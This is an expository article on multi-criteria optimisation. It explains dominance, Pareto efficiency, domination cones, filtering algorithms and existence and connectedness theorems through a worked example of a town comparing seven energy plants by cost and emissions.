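# Multi-criteria optimisation: dominance, Pareto efficiency and choosing one solution from the frontier

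## Decisions with several objectives, and the example used throughout

Multi-criteria optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics for decisions judged on several measures at once, where no option is best on all of them. Textbooks also call it multi-objective, vector or Pareto optimisation. For example, a house should be cheap but also large, and a bridge should be light but also stiff. Ordinary optimisation minimises or maximises one number, so any two options can be ranked by it. With two numbers, this isn't always possible. If one house costs less and another has more rooms, their prices and floor plans don't determine which is better overall. The subject therefore includes a theory of which options are worth considering and many methods for choosing one of them.

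### The parts of the problem

The *decision-maker* is the person or body whose preferences determine the choice. An *option* is anything the decision-maker might pick, and mathematicians usually describe it by a list of numbers, written *x*, such as the thickness of each girder or the sum invested in each fund. The *decision space* is the set of all such lists. Most of them violate some constraint, such as a law of physics, a budget or a regulation. The decision-maker must choose from the *feasible set*, *X*, which contains the lists that satisfy every constraint.

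An *objective* is a function that gives each option one number, such as its price. With *p* objectives, each option has an *objective vector*, the list of its scores:

f(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₚ(x)).

Objective vectors lie in a second space, the *objective space*, which has one axis for each objective. The scores usually have different units.

The two spaces can differ greatly in dimension. *Multiobjective Optimization Theory* (Ehrgott, 2007) includes the example of radiotherapy planning. An option is a list of intensities, one for each small element of each beam, so a plan with ten beams of a hundred elements each needs a thousand numbers. The objective vector has only three entries: how far the dose in the tumour falls short of the prescribed minimum, how far the dose in critical organs exceeds their limit, and the same excess for other healthy tissue. Two quite different beam settings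 may have identical scores, in which case they are the same point in the objective space.

The same lectures use airline crew scheduling to show why a second objective is useful. An airline has to cover each flight with exactly one crew's tour of duty. Minimising cost alone produces tight connections, so a single late aircraft can disrupt the flights that follow. Adding a second objective that penalises tight connections addresses this problem.

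By convention, every objective is a quantity to minimise. This also covers objectives to maximise, because maximising a function is equivalent to minimising its negative (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024, *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*). For example, if more jobs are better, a factory with 60 jobs scores −60 and one with 40 jobs scores −40, so the factory with more jobs has the lower, better score.

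The problem is then to minimise f(x) over all x in X. "Minimise" needs some care here because vectors have only a partial order. In *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, Miettinen (1994) points out that (1, 1) is less than (3, 3), but neither of (1, 3) and (3, 1) is less than the other. Miettinen sets aside the case where one feasible option is lowest on every objective, since that option would be the obvious choice. Miettinen also assumes that the outcome of every option is certain. This is a real restriction, because nobody knows the final cost of a power station when voting on it, and separate branches of the field deal with uncertain outcomes.

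### A town chooses an energy plant

Suppose a town must choose one of seven proposed energy plants. The council judges them on cost (in millions of euros) and yearly emissions (in kilotonnes), and wants both to be low. The figures are invented and small enough to check by hand.

| Plant | Cost (million euros) | Yearly emissions (kilotonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 |
| B | 110 | 32 |
| C | 130 | 30 |
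| D | 145 | 29 |
| E | 200 | 20 |
| F | 150 | 34 |
| G | 100 | 44 |

The options are the seven plants, and all seven are in the feasible set. Plant B's objective vector is (110, 32). If a regulator banned plants that emit more than 42 kilotonnes a year, G would no longer be in the feasible set, because the council could not build it.

The table can be plotted with cost on the horizontal axis and emissions on the vertical one, so that each plant is a dot and dots further left and lower are better. A is at the upper left, and E is at the lower right, far from the other plants. The dots drop steeply from A to B, where an extra 10 million euros removes 8 kilotonnes a year. They then flatten out, with 20 million removing only 2 kilotonnes from B to C and 15 million removing 1 from C to D. The last step, from D to E, costs 55 million and removes 9. Because of that late drop, C and D lie slightly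 above the straight line from B to E, by about 0.7 and 1.7 kilotonnes. G is directly above A, and F is above and to the right of B, C and D. There is no plant in the lower left corner, at a cost of 100 million and emissions of 20 kilotonnes.

The seven proposals are an easy case. Emmerich and Deutz, like Miettinen, separate problems with a short list of known alternatives from problems where the feasible set is too large to inspect and the analyst (the person or program responsible for the mathematics) must first find the good options. The radiotherapy case is of the second kind. "Better" means the same thing in both kinds of problem, so a table of seven plants can illustrate most of the theory. The table can't illustrate continuity, though. The radiotherapy planner can change a beam slightly and get a slightly different plan, whereas the town has no proposal that falls between D and E.

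### Discarding and choosing

A council that cares only about cost and emissions can rule out two of the seven plants, whatever it would pay to avoid a kilotonne of emissions. G costs the same as A and emits 4 kilotonnes more. F costs 40 million more than B and emits 2 kilotonnes more. A *dominates* G and B dominates F, which means that the first plant in each pair is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on at least one.

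Miettinen quotes a 1985 remark by Rosenthal that a rational decision-maker would never deliberately select a dominated point, and that this may be the only important statement in the field that provokes no disagreement. Rosenthal added the condition that less of each objective is always at least as welcome as more, or the reverse for objectives to maximise. He gave a deer herd as an exception, since people generally like to see more deer until the herd eats all the forest undergrowth.

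The second condition, which is easier to overlook, is that the list of objectives must be complete. Suppose the council wants a derelict railway yard cleaned up, and F is the only proposal that would do it. Then the council has a third objective that it never wrote down, and the case against F no longer holds.

Removing F and G leaves five plants, and the same argument cannot remove any of them. Choosing E over A costs another 100 million euros and saves 20 kilotonnes a year, but the table does not show whether that saving is worth the money. A poor town and a rich one could choose different plants from the same figures without either making a mistake. According to Miettinen, the remaining options are all equally good mathematically, and choosing one takes information that the objective functions do not contain. The decision-maker has to supply that information, or a rule has to take the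 decision-maker's place.

People can easily set an exchange rate between cost and emissions by accident. Someone who adds the two columns gets 140 for A, 142 for B and 220 for E, and would build A. That sum treats a kilotonne as worth one million euros, which perhaps nobody on the council believes. If they had recorded emissions in tonnes, they would have chosen E.

### Where the ideas came from

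Discarding the inferior options still leaves the problem of choosing among the rest, which is as old as the subject. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth asked where two people bargaining over a contract will stop. Each has a utility that depends on the terms. They keep changing the terms as long as some small change would raise both utilities, and they stop at a point where every small step that helps one hurts the other. Edgeworth called the line of such points the contract curve. He used the example of Robinson Crusoe paying Friday wages for labour, where Crusoe wants to move one way along the curve and Friday the other. Edgeworth concluded that the point they end on is arbitrary unless arbitration or competition from other bargainers settles it.

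The economist Vilfredo Pareto described much the same condition for a whole community. Its members enjoy maximum "ophelimity", his word for utility, when any small move would please some and displease others. Textbooks often date the idea to 1896. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, traces the name "Pareto optimality" to a passage in Pareto's *Manuale di Economia Politica* of 1906.

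For Edgeworth and Pareto, the scores were the utilities of different people. The economist Tjalling Koopmans applied the idea to goods. In *Efficient Allocation of Resources* (1951), he describes a production plan by its net flows of commodities, with outputs positive and inputs negative, so burning less coal raises a score just as making more steel does. A plan is efficient if no other attainable plan has every flow at least as large and some flow larger. Koopmans granted that efficient production is connected to the question of who should receive the goods, since people's rewards affect how much they work, but held that economists could usefully study it while leaving that question open.

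In the same year, the mathematicians Kuhn and Tucker extended the notion in *Nonlinear Programming* from Koopmans's production plans to any list of differentiable functions, and called this the vector maximum problem. (They and Koopmans maximise, so their inequalities run the opposite way from the ones here.) According to Ehrgott, this seems to be the first mathematical treatment of optimising several functions. Kuhn and Tucker also noticed that some efficient solutions have an unattractive property, and they confined their theorems to the rest, which they called proper.

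None of these mathematical works mentions Pareto. The phrase began with another economist, I. M. D. Little, who wrote of a Pareto "optimum" in 1950, and the earliest mathematical journal articles Ehrgott found that use it date from 1970. By then other names were established, so the literature still uses "efficient", "admissible", "noninferior", "nondominated" and "Pareto optimal" for the same idea. It is common and useful to call an option efficient and its objective vector nondominated. For example, Plant B is efficient and its objective vector, (110, 32), is nondominated.

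### When to ask for preferences

The choice among the non-dominated options depends on the decision-maker's preferences, so methods are usually classified by the stage at which the analyst asks about those preferences. Miettinen takes this classification from Hwang and Masud's 1979 survey.

In *a priori* methods, the council states its preferences before the search, and the analyst builds them into a calculation that selects one plant. This often takes little computing, but the council commits itself before seeing the options. If it limits emissions to 25 kilotonnes, only E qualifies, at 200 million euros, and the council may then realise that it does not want so strict a limit. Miettinen adds that people find it extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to express their preferences as a formula, and that someone who manages it may still distrust the single answer and want to see alternatives.

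With *a posteriori* methods, the analyst instead computes the efficient options, or a decent sample of them, and asks the decision-maker to pick one afterwards. This is clearly the right approach for the town, because five plants fit on a page. It gets harder as problems grow. Finding the efficient set can take a lot of computation, a person may struggle to choose among hundreds of alternatives, and there is no simple way to plot the options when there are more than two or three objectives.

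With *interactive* methods, the analyst asks questions throughout the search. Suppose the analyst shows the council plant B, and the council replies that 32 kilotonnes is too much and that it would spend up to 40 million euros more to do better. The cleanest plant within 150 million is D, at 145 million and 29 kilotonnes. The council now sees that a reduction of 3 kilotonnes costs 35 million euros. It may go back to B, or it may decide that if it is going to spend substantially more than B costs, it would rather have E. Either way, it has learned something about its preferences that it could not have stated at the start. The drawback is that answering the questions takes up the council's time.

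Hwang and Masud have a fourth class for cases where no one is available to ask. The analyst then applies a neutral rule and reports the result.

Fiala and Stehfest's *Survey of Techniques for Solving Linear Vector Maximum Problems* also sorts techniques by procedure, into those that first determine the whole efficient set, those that are interactive, and those that replace the objectives with one substitute function. The first two groups closely match the "after" and "during" classes. The third matches less closely, because a substitute function may express preferences stated beforehand or may be a neutral rule. The survey also compares techniques for practicality and political acceptability, which is a sensible test for a council that has to defend its plant in public.

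These groupings are only rough. Miettinen cites a 1983 review by Despontin, Moscarola and Spronk, who tried every classification they could think of and found that each produced more than 50 per cent exceptions. A weighted sum of the objectives, for instance, can fall into different groups depending on how the weights are chosen. It is an "after" method if an analyst varies the weights to generate many efficient options, a "before" method if the council fixes them in advance, and an interactive method if the council adjusts them after seeing each answer.

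## Dominance: when one option is at least as good on every objective

Whichever method the council uses, it can first discard the dominated plants, F and G. Dominance has three versions, which differ in how they treat ties.

### Three relations between objective vectors

Let y′ and y be two objective vectors with p entries each.

- y′ *weakly dominates* y if y′ᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every objective i.
- y′ *dominates* y if it weakly dominates y and y′ᵢ < yᵢ for at least one objective i.
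- y′ *strictly dominates* y if y′ᵢ < yᵢ for every objective i.

Plants B, C and D strictly dominate F, because each is both cheaper and cleaner. A dominates G but not strictly, since they cost the same. Every vector weakly dominates itself but does not dominate itself. Two plants are *incomparable* if neither weakly dominates the other. These names vary between textbooks, so it helps to check the definitions before using a theorem.

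Dominance is a *strict partial order*, which means that no vector dominates itself and that the relation is transitive. To prove transitivity, suppose y″ dominates y′ and y′ dominates y. Then y″ᵢ ≤ y′ᵢ ≤ yᵢ on every objective i, and y″ₖ < y′ₖ ≤ yₖ on some objective k, so y″ dominates y. Two vectors therefore can never dominate each other, because then each would dominate itself.

Because dominance is transitive, the council can safely delete a dominated plant at once. If F dominated some eighth proposal, B would dominate it too, so the council does not need to keep F to rule that proposal out.

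Dominance gives only a partial order because many pairs are incomparable. The seven plants form 21 pairs, but only four are comparable: A dominates G, and B, C and D each dominate F.

Incomparable does not mean equally good. If two plants each tie with A, they must tie with each other, but two plants that are each incomparable with A need not be incomparable with each other. For example, A is incomparable with B and with F, which is cheaper but dirtier than A, yet B dominates F. So no single score can reproduce the dominance relation while giving incomparable plants equal scores. A score can respect dominance, but it will also rank some incomparable pairs.

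Two different options, such as two radiotherapy plans, may have identical scores, in which case each weakly dominates the other. Emmerich and Deutz therefore call weak dominance a partial order on objective vectors but only a *preorder* (a reflexive and transitive relation) on options.

### Dominance as a cone

Dominance can also be described geometrically, which makes it easier to generalise. A vector y′ dominates y exactly when y − y′ is nonzero and has no negative entries. For example, subtracting B's vector from F's gives (40, 2), so B dominates F. Subtracting A's from F's gives (50, −6), so A does not dominate F.

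The vectors with no negative entries form a *cone*, meaning that any positive multiple of a member is also a member. With two objectives, this cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. If the council places the corner of this quarter-plane on B in the plot, B dominates every other point in it, including F. A point strictly dominates the points in the interior of its cone. G lies directly above A, on the edge of A's cone, so A dominates G, but not strictly.

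Dominance is transitive because the sum of two members of the cone is also a member. Two vectors cannot dominate each other because the cone is *pointed*, meaning that it contains both d and −d only when d is zero. Any other cone with these two properties also defines a strict partial order.

Conversely, if adding the same vector to both options, or multiplying both by the same positive number, never changes their relation in a partial order, then some cone generates that order. Emmerich and Deutz credit this result to V. Noghin. They state it for cones with finitely many edges, but it also holds for round cones, such as their own example of the places and times that a particle with a speed limit can still reach.

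For the town, the condition about adding a vector means that raising every bid by 300 million euros would not change any of the comparisons. This is harmless for ordinary dominance, but more questionable once the cone reflects how much the town values lower emissions, since a town that has already spent 400 million may be less willing to pay for clean air.

### Larger cones for partial preferences

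A council that cannot name an exact price for a kilotonne may still be sure that the price lies in some range. Ordinary dominance does not use that knowledge. *Cone convexity, cone extreme points, and nondominated solutions in decision problems*, by the operations researcher Po-Lung Yu (1974), develops a theory that does. Yu and Leitmann (1974) give a shorter account in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*.

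A *domination factor* for an objective vector y is a direction d such that the decision-maker prefers y to y + λd for every positive λ. The domination factors for y, together with the zero vector, form a set D(y), and the collection of these sets is the *domination structure*. In the simplest case, D(y) is the same convex cone for every y. Ordinary dominance is the case where that cone consists of all vectors with no negative entries.

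Suppose the council would pay at least 1 million euros, and at most 8 million, to remove one kilotonne from the yearly emissions. At a price of v million, the total burden of a plant is its cost plus v times its emissions. If one plant has a cost difference d₁ and an emissions difference d₂ relative to another, the difference in burden is d₁ + v·d₂. This is a straight line in v, so if it is not negative at v = 1 or at v = 8, it is not negative anywhere between. The domination cone is therefore the set of differences with

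d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0 and d₁ + 8d₂ ≥ 0.

Yu and Leitmann work through the same example with a ratio between 1 and 3. The analyst can compute each plant's burden at both ends of the range and apply ordinary dominance to those two numbers. The table shows the results for the ranges 1 to 8 and 2 to 6, with burdens in millions of euros.

| Plant | Burden at 1 | Burden at 8 | Burden at 2 | Burden at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
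| A | 140 | 420 | 180 | 340 |
| B | 142 | 366 | 174 | 302 |
| C | 160 | 370 | 190 | 310 |
| D | 174 | 377 | 203 | 319 |
| E | 220 | 360 | 240 | 320 |
| F | 184 | 422 | 218 | 354 |
| G | 144 | 452 | 188 | 364 |

With the range 1 to 8, only A, B and E remain. B now dominates C, although C is cleaner, because C's extra 2 kilotonnes of reduction cost another 20 million euros. That is 10 million per kilotonne, more than the council would ever pay. B dominates D in the same way.

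With a price range of 2 to 6 million euros per kilotonne, B has the lowest burden at both ends and is the only option left. Moving from A to B costs 1.25 million euros per kilotonne, and moving from B to E costs 7.5 million. B is therefore the choice for any price range between those two figures, so the council doesn't have to agree on a single price.

A narrower price range widens the cone. If the council allowed any positive price, the cone would shrink back to the quarter-plane. If it fixed a single price, the cone would become a half-plane, and every pair of plants would be either ranked or tied. Yu and Leitmann point out that these extremes are far apart when there are many objectives. With six, the ordinary cone fills 1/64 of the space, while the cone for a fixed set of weights fills half. They argue that most real decisions fall in between, because people have more information than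 ordinary dominance uses but less than fixed weights require.

A plant survives if no single rival beats it over the whole range, but it may still not be the best plant at any price in that range. With a range of 1 to 11, C survives again, yet at every price some other plant has a lower burden. A wrong bound can also eliminate the best plant. If a kilotonne is worth 1.1 million euros to the town, A is the best choice, but a council that started from the range 2 to 6 would have discarded it.

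The price may also change along the frontier. Yu's structures allow for this by letting D(y) differ from point to point, but dominance may then stop being transitive, and deleting dominated options one at a time is no longer safe. (The council's price range also differs from the bound on trade-offs at a single point, which defines proper efficiency.)

### Why dominance weakens as objectives are added

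Adding an objective gives each option another chance to be better at something, as counting the railway yard did for F. But it can shrink the nondominated set when options tie, although Emmerich and Deutz state that new objectives always enlarge it. Suppose two contractors offer plant B at the same cost and emissions, and both offers are nondominated. If the council then adds noise as an objective, the quieter offer dominates the other, and the set shrinks. Without ties, a nondominated option stays nondominated, because anything that dominates it on all the objectives would already have dominated it on the original ones.

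Dominance becomes rarer as the number of objectives grows. Mathematicians usually calculate how quickly this happens for random options, assuming that an option's rank on one objective is independent of its ranks on the others and that no two options tie. One given option then has a 1/2 chance of beating another on each objective, so the chance that it dominates the other is 2⁻ᵖ, where p is the number of objectives. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026) start their analysis from this result in *From Gaussian to stable and back*. The chance is 1/4 with two objectives, 1/32 with five and 1/1,024 with ten.

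Let m(n, p) be the expected number of nondominated options among n options with p objectives. With one objective, only the best option survives, so m(n, 1) = 1. With more, line the options up by the last objective, best first. The option in place i beats all the later ones on that objective, so only the i − 1 options ahead of it can dominate it. They already beat it on the last objective. It therefore survives exactly when it is nondominated among the first i options on the other p − 1 objectives. Since the ranks are independent, it is equally likely to be any one of those i options, and its chance of surviving is m(i, p − 1)/i. Adding up these chances gives

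m(n, p) = m(1, p − 1)/1 + m(2, p − 1)/2 + … + m(n, p − 1)/n.

With two objectives this is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For large n, the count is close to (ln n)ᵖ⁻¹/(p − 1)!, where ln is the natural logarithm. *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets* (Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz, 2005) uses the same recursion to estimate the cost of database queries that return only nondominated records. According to *Maxima in Hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and colleagues, 2005), Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel were the first to study how this count is distributed.

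| Expected number of nondominated options | 2 objectives | 3 objectives | 4 objectives | 5 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 options, from the recursion | 5.2 | 14.3 | 27.9 | 43.9 |
| 100 options, from the large-n formula | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.3 | 18.7 |
| 1,000,000 options, from the recursion | 14.4 | 104 | 509 | 1,880 |

The large-n formula is inaccurate for a list of ordinary length. With 100 options and five objectives, it gives less than half the true figure. With ten objectives, the recursion gives about 94 undominated options out of 100.

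With more objectives, dominance soon becomes unlikely to eliminate any options. One hundred options form 9,900 ordered pairs, and with 20 objectives the chance that the first option in a pair dominates the second is about one in a million, so the chance that any option dominates another is below 1 per cent. For n options, the change from usually eliminating some to usually eliminating none comes at about 2.885 × ln n objectives, according to *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026). For 100 options that is about 13 objectives, and the expected number eliminated is roughly one.

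Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, when n is large, the number of dominated options follows a bell curve for most numbers of objectives below the point where it reaches zero. Between about 2.32 × ln n and 2.46 × ln n objectives, however, the distribution is lopsided, with occasional very high values caused by rare options that dominate very many others.

These figures assume that the objectives are independent, which real objectives rarely are. If two objectives rank the options identically, one option dominates all the rest, and if they rank them in reverse order, every option survives. Bai and colleagues give a formula for an intermediate case, in which high scores are good but the sum of an option's scores cannot exceed a fixed limit, so an option near the limit can improve on one objective only by getting worse on another. The number of survivors then grows like n to the power (p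 − 1)/p, which is much faster than any power of ln n. With two objectives, about 17 of 100 options survive and about 1,770 of a million, compared with 5 and 14 under independence.

Cost and emissions also conflict among the town's seven plants. If the two were independent, an average of about 2.6 plants would be non-dominated, and there would be five or more only about 4 per cent of the time.

Godfrey and colleagues note that the expected number of non-dominated options falls when many options share the same scores, as they do when a committee rates everything from 1 to 5. With enough options, some option gets the top rating on every objective, and it dominates all the others except those with identical ratings.

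When dominance removes too few options, it can be relaxed so that an option wins if it is better on most objectives, but this rule can produce cycles. Suppose three options have scores (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), where lower is better. The first beats the second on two of the three objectives, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Deleting every option that loses to another would leave none.

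### Filtering a list

The simplest way to find the nondominated options in a list is to compare every pair. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons of up to p numbers each, which is 21 for the seven plants, 4,950 for a hundred options and about 500 billion for a million. If all the options are incomparable and the analyst knows nothing else about them, every comparison is necessary.

Keeping a running list is usually much quicker. The analyst takes the options one at a time and drops each one that is dominated by something on the list. Otherwise, the analyst adds the option and deletes anything it dominates. The work depends on how long the list gets. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) shows that, for random independent options, the number that ever join the list has the same distribution as the number of non-dominated options with one more objective,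 because order of arrival acts as the extra objective. With 100 such options and two objectives, about 14 join the list and about 5 remain at the end.

If the analyst first sorts the options by the sum of their scores, a dominating option always comes before the ones it dominates, so no option has to be removed from the list once it has been added. For the plants the order is A, B, G, C, D, F, E. G is eliminated by its first comparison, with A, and F by its second, with B. The method takes 13 comparisons instead of 21. The sum can add euros to kilotonnes because any positive weights keep a dominating option ahead of those it dominates. Godfrey and colleagues built a refined version of this method that discards many options during the sort, and proved that its average running time is proportional to p × n when the objectives are independent and uniformly distributed.

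These methods can still take time proportional to n² if nearly every option is nondominated. In 1975 Kung, Luce and Preparata published an algorithm with a much better worst-case running time. For two objectives, the analyst sorts the plants by cost, breaking ties by emissions, then goes through the list once and keeps each plant that is cleaner than every plant before it. In the order A, G, B, C, D, F, E, this drops G, which is no cleaner than A (40 kilotonnes), and F, which is no cleaner than D (29 kilotonnes). Sorting takes nearly all the time, which is proportional to n log n.

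For more objectives, the algorithm works by repeated halving:

1. Sort the options by the last objective and split them into a better half and a worse half.
2. Filter each half separately, by the same method.
3. Delete from the worse half every option that something in the better half dominates.

If the sort breaks ties correctly, no option in the worse half can dominate one in the better half. Every option in the better half is at least as good on the last objective as every option in the worse half, so the third step needs to compare only the other p − 1 objectives. The algorithm halves the options again for this smaller problem, removing objectives one by one until few enough remain for a direct pass. The total time is at most proportional to n log n for two or three objectives and to n(log n)ᵖ⁻² for four or more.

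The exponent makes the guarantee much weaker when there are many objectives. For a million options, log n (to base 2) is about 20. With five objectives the bound is about 8,000 steps per option, far below the million comparisons per option of the pairwise method. With seven it is about 3 million, which is worse than the pairwise bound. Godfrey and colleagues proved that the average case has a similar problem, since the algorithm's average time is at least proportional to (p − 1)ᵖ⁻³ × n. The factor in front of n is 16 with five objectives and about 4.8 million with ten. With ten objectives the simple running list is the better choice, although most of a million options may survive the filter if the objectives conflict. An analyst who needs a shorter list can use approximate dominance, which also discards options that another option comes within a set tolerance of dominating.

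## Efficient solutions and the frontier they form

Filtering the town's list leaves plants A, B, C, D and E. These are the efficient plants, and their objective vectors form the frontier. Each version of dominance has a matching version of efficiency, and the versions of efficiency also differ in how they treat ties.

### Weak, ordinary and strict efficiency

A feasible option is

- *weakly efficient* if no feasible option strictly dominates it, so none is better on every objective;
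- *efficient* if no feasible option dominates it;
- *strictly efficient* if no other feasible option weakly dominates it, so none even ties with it.

An option that strictly dominates another also dominates it, and one that dominates another also weakly dominates it. Every strictly efficient option is therefore efficient, and every efficient option is weakly efficient. (Properly efficient options, which have bounded trade-offs, are a subset of the efficient ones.)

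Plants A to E are all strictly efficient, because no two have the same scores. If two contractors offered plant B at the same cost and emissions, both offers would be efficient but neither would be strictly efficient. G is weakly efficient because no plant costs less than its 100 million euros, so none can beat it on both objectives. But G is not efficient, because A dominates it. F is not even weakly efficient, since B, C and D strictly dominate it.

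Weak efficiency matters mainly because some methods guarantee only that. An analyst who asks a computer for the cheapest plant may get plant G. *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* (Wierzbicki, 1998) calls the concept too weak for applications and gives the example of a rule that judges each option only by its worst score. The rule cannot separate two options with the same worst score, even if one is better on everything else. According to Wierzbicki, this often happens in linear and discrete models, and at least one Matlab toolbox offered the rule without a warning.

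G is efficient if the council looks at cost alone, since it ties for cheapest. More generally, any option that is efficient for some of the objectives is weakly efficient when all of them are considered together, because an option that beat it on every objective would also beat it on those few. The converse, that every weakly efficient option is efficient for some subset of the objectives, holds for convex problems, and *Existence, proper Pareto reducibility, and connectedness in multi-objective optimization* (Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh, 2015) gives a short proof. A problem is *convex* if the feasible set contains every mixture βx + (1 − β)x′ of two of its members, with β between 0 and 1, and if each objective's value at the mixture is at most the same mixture of its values at x and x′.

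The converse can fail for the town's list, which is not convex. Suppose an eighth plant cost 130 million and emitted 32 kilotonnes. B would tie with it on emissions and C on cost, but no plant would beat it on both, so it would be weakly efficient. Yet it would not be efficient for cost alone, emissions alone, or the two together.

### What efficiency does not mean

An efficient option need not do well on every objective. E costs twice as much as A, and A emits twice as much as E, yet both are efficient. Any option that is strictly better than every other option on one objective is efficient, however badly it does on the others.

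Efficiency does not imply fairness either. Suppose the objectives are different people's utilities, as they were for Edgeworth and Pareto. If one person owns everything and values all of it, the allocation is efficient, because giving anything to someone else would leave the owner worse off.

An efficient option can also be worse than a dominated one. F costs 50 million euros less than E and emits 14 kilotonnes more. A council that would pay less than about 3.6 million per kilotonne prefers F to E, although F is dominated and E is efficient. If the council has provisionally chosen F, it can safely switch to B, C or D, but switching to E just because it is on the frontier could be a mistake.

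Whether an option is efficient also depends on which other options are available. If the bidders behind B, C and D withdrew, F would become efficient without any change to its design. Sometimes every feasible option is efficient, which Benson called *complete efficiency* in 1991. Miettinen reports Benson's view that this may be more common than people think, for example in transportation problems. Testing for it first could make it unnecessary to search for the efficient options, but Benson knew of no algorithm that did so.

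### When efficient options exist

A finite list always contains an efficient option, but an infinite feasible set may contain none. Suppose a manufacturer can build a plant at any cost above 100 million euros with any emissions above 20 kilotonnes, but cannot reach either limit. Whichever plant the council picks, another is slightly cheaper and slightly cleaner. This can also happen when scores can improve without limit, for example when both objectives equal x and x can be any number.

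Sometimes an efficient option exists but is of little use. Suppose the council can build either A or, for 110 million, a plant with any positive level of emissions. A is efficient because every other plant costs more. No other plant is efficient, because a cleaner one is always available at the same price. A council that kept only the efficient options would keep A, which emits 40 kilotonnes, and discard a plant that emits 1 kilotonne for 10 million more.

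The council therefore needs the stronger guarantee that every option has an efficient one that matches or dominates it. Textbooks call this *external stability* or the *domination property*. It holds whenever the set Y of feasible objective vectors is nonempty and *compact* (bounded and containing all its boundary points).

**Theorem.** If Y is nonempty and compact, then for every y⁰ in Y there is a nondominated point y* in Y that equals or dominates y⁰.

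The proof minimises the sum of the objectives over the points that are at least as good as y⁰:

1. Let T be the set of points y in Y with yᵢ ≤ y⁰ᵢ for every objective i. T contains y⁰, so it is not empty. It is also compact, because the inequalities allow equality and so keep the boundary.
2. The sum y₁ + y₂ + … + yₚ is continuous, so it has a lowest value on T. Let y* be a point where it takes that value.
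3. Suppose some y in Y dominated y*. Then y would be at least as good as y*, and so at least as good as y⁰, which would place it in T. But its sum would be lower than that of y*, which is impossible.

So y* is nondominated, and since it is in T, it equals or dominates y⁰. Voorneveld and van den Nouweland prove the result this way for maximisation in *An Axiomatization of the Euclidean Compromise Solution*. Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh offer the same argument as a simpler alternative to the textbook proof, which relies on Zorn's lemma, a fairly abstract result from set theory.

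For plant F, the set T contains B, C, D and F, whose sums are 142, 160, 174 and 184, so the proof gives B. With a weight of 20 million euros per kilotonne, it would give D. The theorem guarantees that F has an efficient replacement, but which replacement the proof gives depends on the weights.

Benson turned nearly the same calculation into a test for efficiency in 1978, as Miettinen describes. Starting from a given option, the analyst maximises the total improvement over all objectives without letting any of them get worse. The option is efficient exactly when the maximum is zero. Starting from F, the maximum is 42, reached at B. Starting from G, it is 4, reached at A, so if a method returns G, the test can also replace it with A. Miettinen warns that this extra optimisation can take a great deal of computation in practical problems.

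### Weaker conditions for existence

If the set of feasible options is compact and the objectives are continuous, then Y is compact. Ehrgott notes that semicontinuity, a one-sided form of continuity, is enough for an efficient solution to exist.

The theorem's proof uses only the compactness of T, so the theorem still holds if some plants are infinitely expensive or dirty. If T is compact for a single y⁰, at least one nondominated point exists. If it is compact for every y⁰, the domination property holds. Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh weaken this second condition to *semicompactness*. Each feasible point defines a set containing all vectors that are not at least as good as it. Semicompactness requires that if any collection of these sets covers Y, finitely many of them already cover it.

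If Y is closed and convex, the domination property holds whenever Y has at least one nondominated point. If T were not compact for some y⁰, it would be unbounded, and Y would contain a half-line of improvements. In a closed convex set, one can follow the same direction from every point, so no point would be nondominated. The result does not apply to the family of plants at 110 million euros, because the set of their scores together with A's is neither closed nor convex.

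The theorem also holds for the wider domination cones that express partial preferences, if the analyst uses a suitable weighted sum instead of the plain one. For a council that values a kilotonne at between 1 and 8 million euros, any price strictly between those values gives a suitable weighting. General cones need some care. Miettinen records that Benson published conditions for the domination property in 1983 and Luc corrected them a year later.

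### Whether the frontier is in one piece

A set is *connected* if no two disjoint open sets can divide it into two nonempty parts. According to Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh, an analyst may be able to explore a connected frontier by local search from a single nondominated point, and connectedness makes the final choice easier.

In 1978 Naccache proved that the frontier is connected if Y is closed and convex and T is compact for every y⁰. Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh showed that the condition on T is unnecessary, because it holds whenever Y is closed and convex and the frontier is nonempty.

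These results concern the objective space. For the decision space, where the options lie, Warburton proved the classical theorem in 1983. The weakly efficient set is connected if the feasible set is convex and compact and the objectives are *quasiconvex*, meaning that a mixture of two options never scores worse than the worse of the two. Warburton proved that the efficient set is connected only for some quasiconvex objectives.

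Vu (2026), in *A connectedness result for convex polynomial multi-objective optimization without boundedness*, drops the requirement that the feasible set be bounded, for convex problems whose objectives and constraints are polynomials. Linear problems never needed it. One of Vu's examples shows the difficulty. The option is any pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the objectives are

f₁ = x₁² + x₂² and f₂ = (x₁ − 1)².

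In a convex problem, the weakly efficient options are exactly those that minimise some weighted sum of the objectives with nonnegative weights that are not all zero. If f₂ has weight t and f₁ has weight 1 − t, the only minimiser for t below 1 is (t, 0). At t = 1, f₁ has weight zero and every point on the line x₁ = 1 is a minimiser. The earlier proofs don't apply here because they need bounded sets of minimisers. The weakly efficient set is still connected, since the line meets the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but only the points on the segment are efficient.

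Vu first proves the result for two objectives. When both weights are positive, the minimisers stay inside one bounded region unless both objectives are constant along some direction in which the feasible set extends forever. In that case, Vu removes a dimension and repeats the argument. For more than two objectives, Vu draws a straight line from each set of weights to one fixed set, and each line gives a problem with two objectives. The theorem answers half of a question that N. D. Yen published in 2012 about convex quadratic problems, but doesn't address the other half, which is about efficient solutions.

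Without convexity, the frontier can have gaps. Suppose an engineer can vary the cost of a design continuously. Emissions fall to 30 kilotonnes at 130 million euros, rise to 33 at 140 million because the design then needs a second boiler, and fall again, reaching 30 at 160 million. The design at 130 million dominates every more expensive design up to and including the one at 160 million, so none of those are on the frontier.

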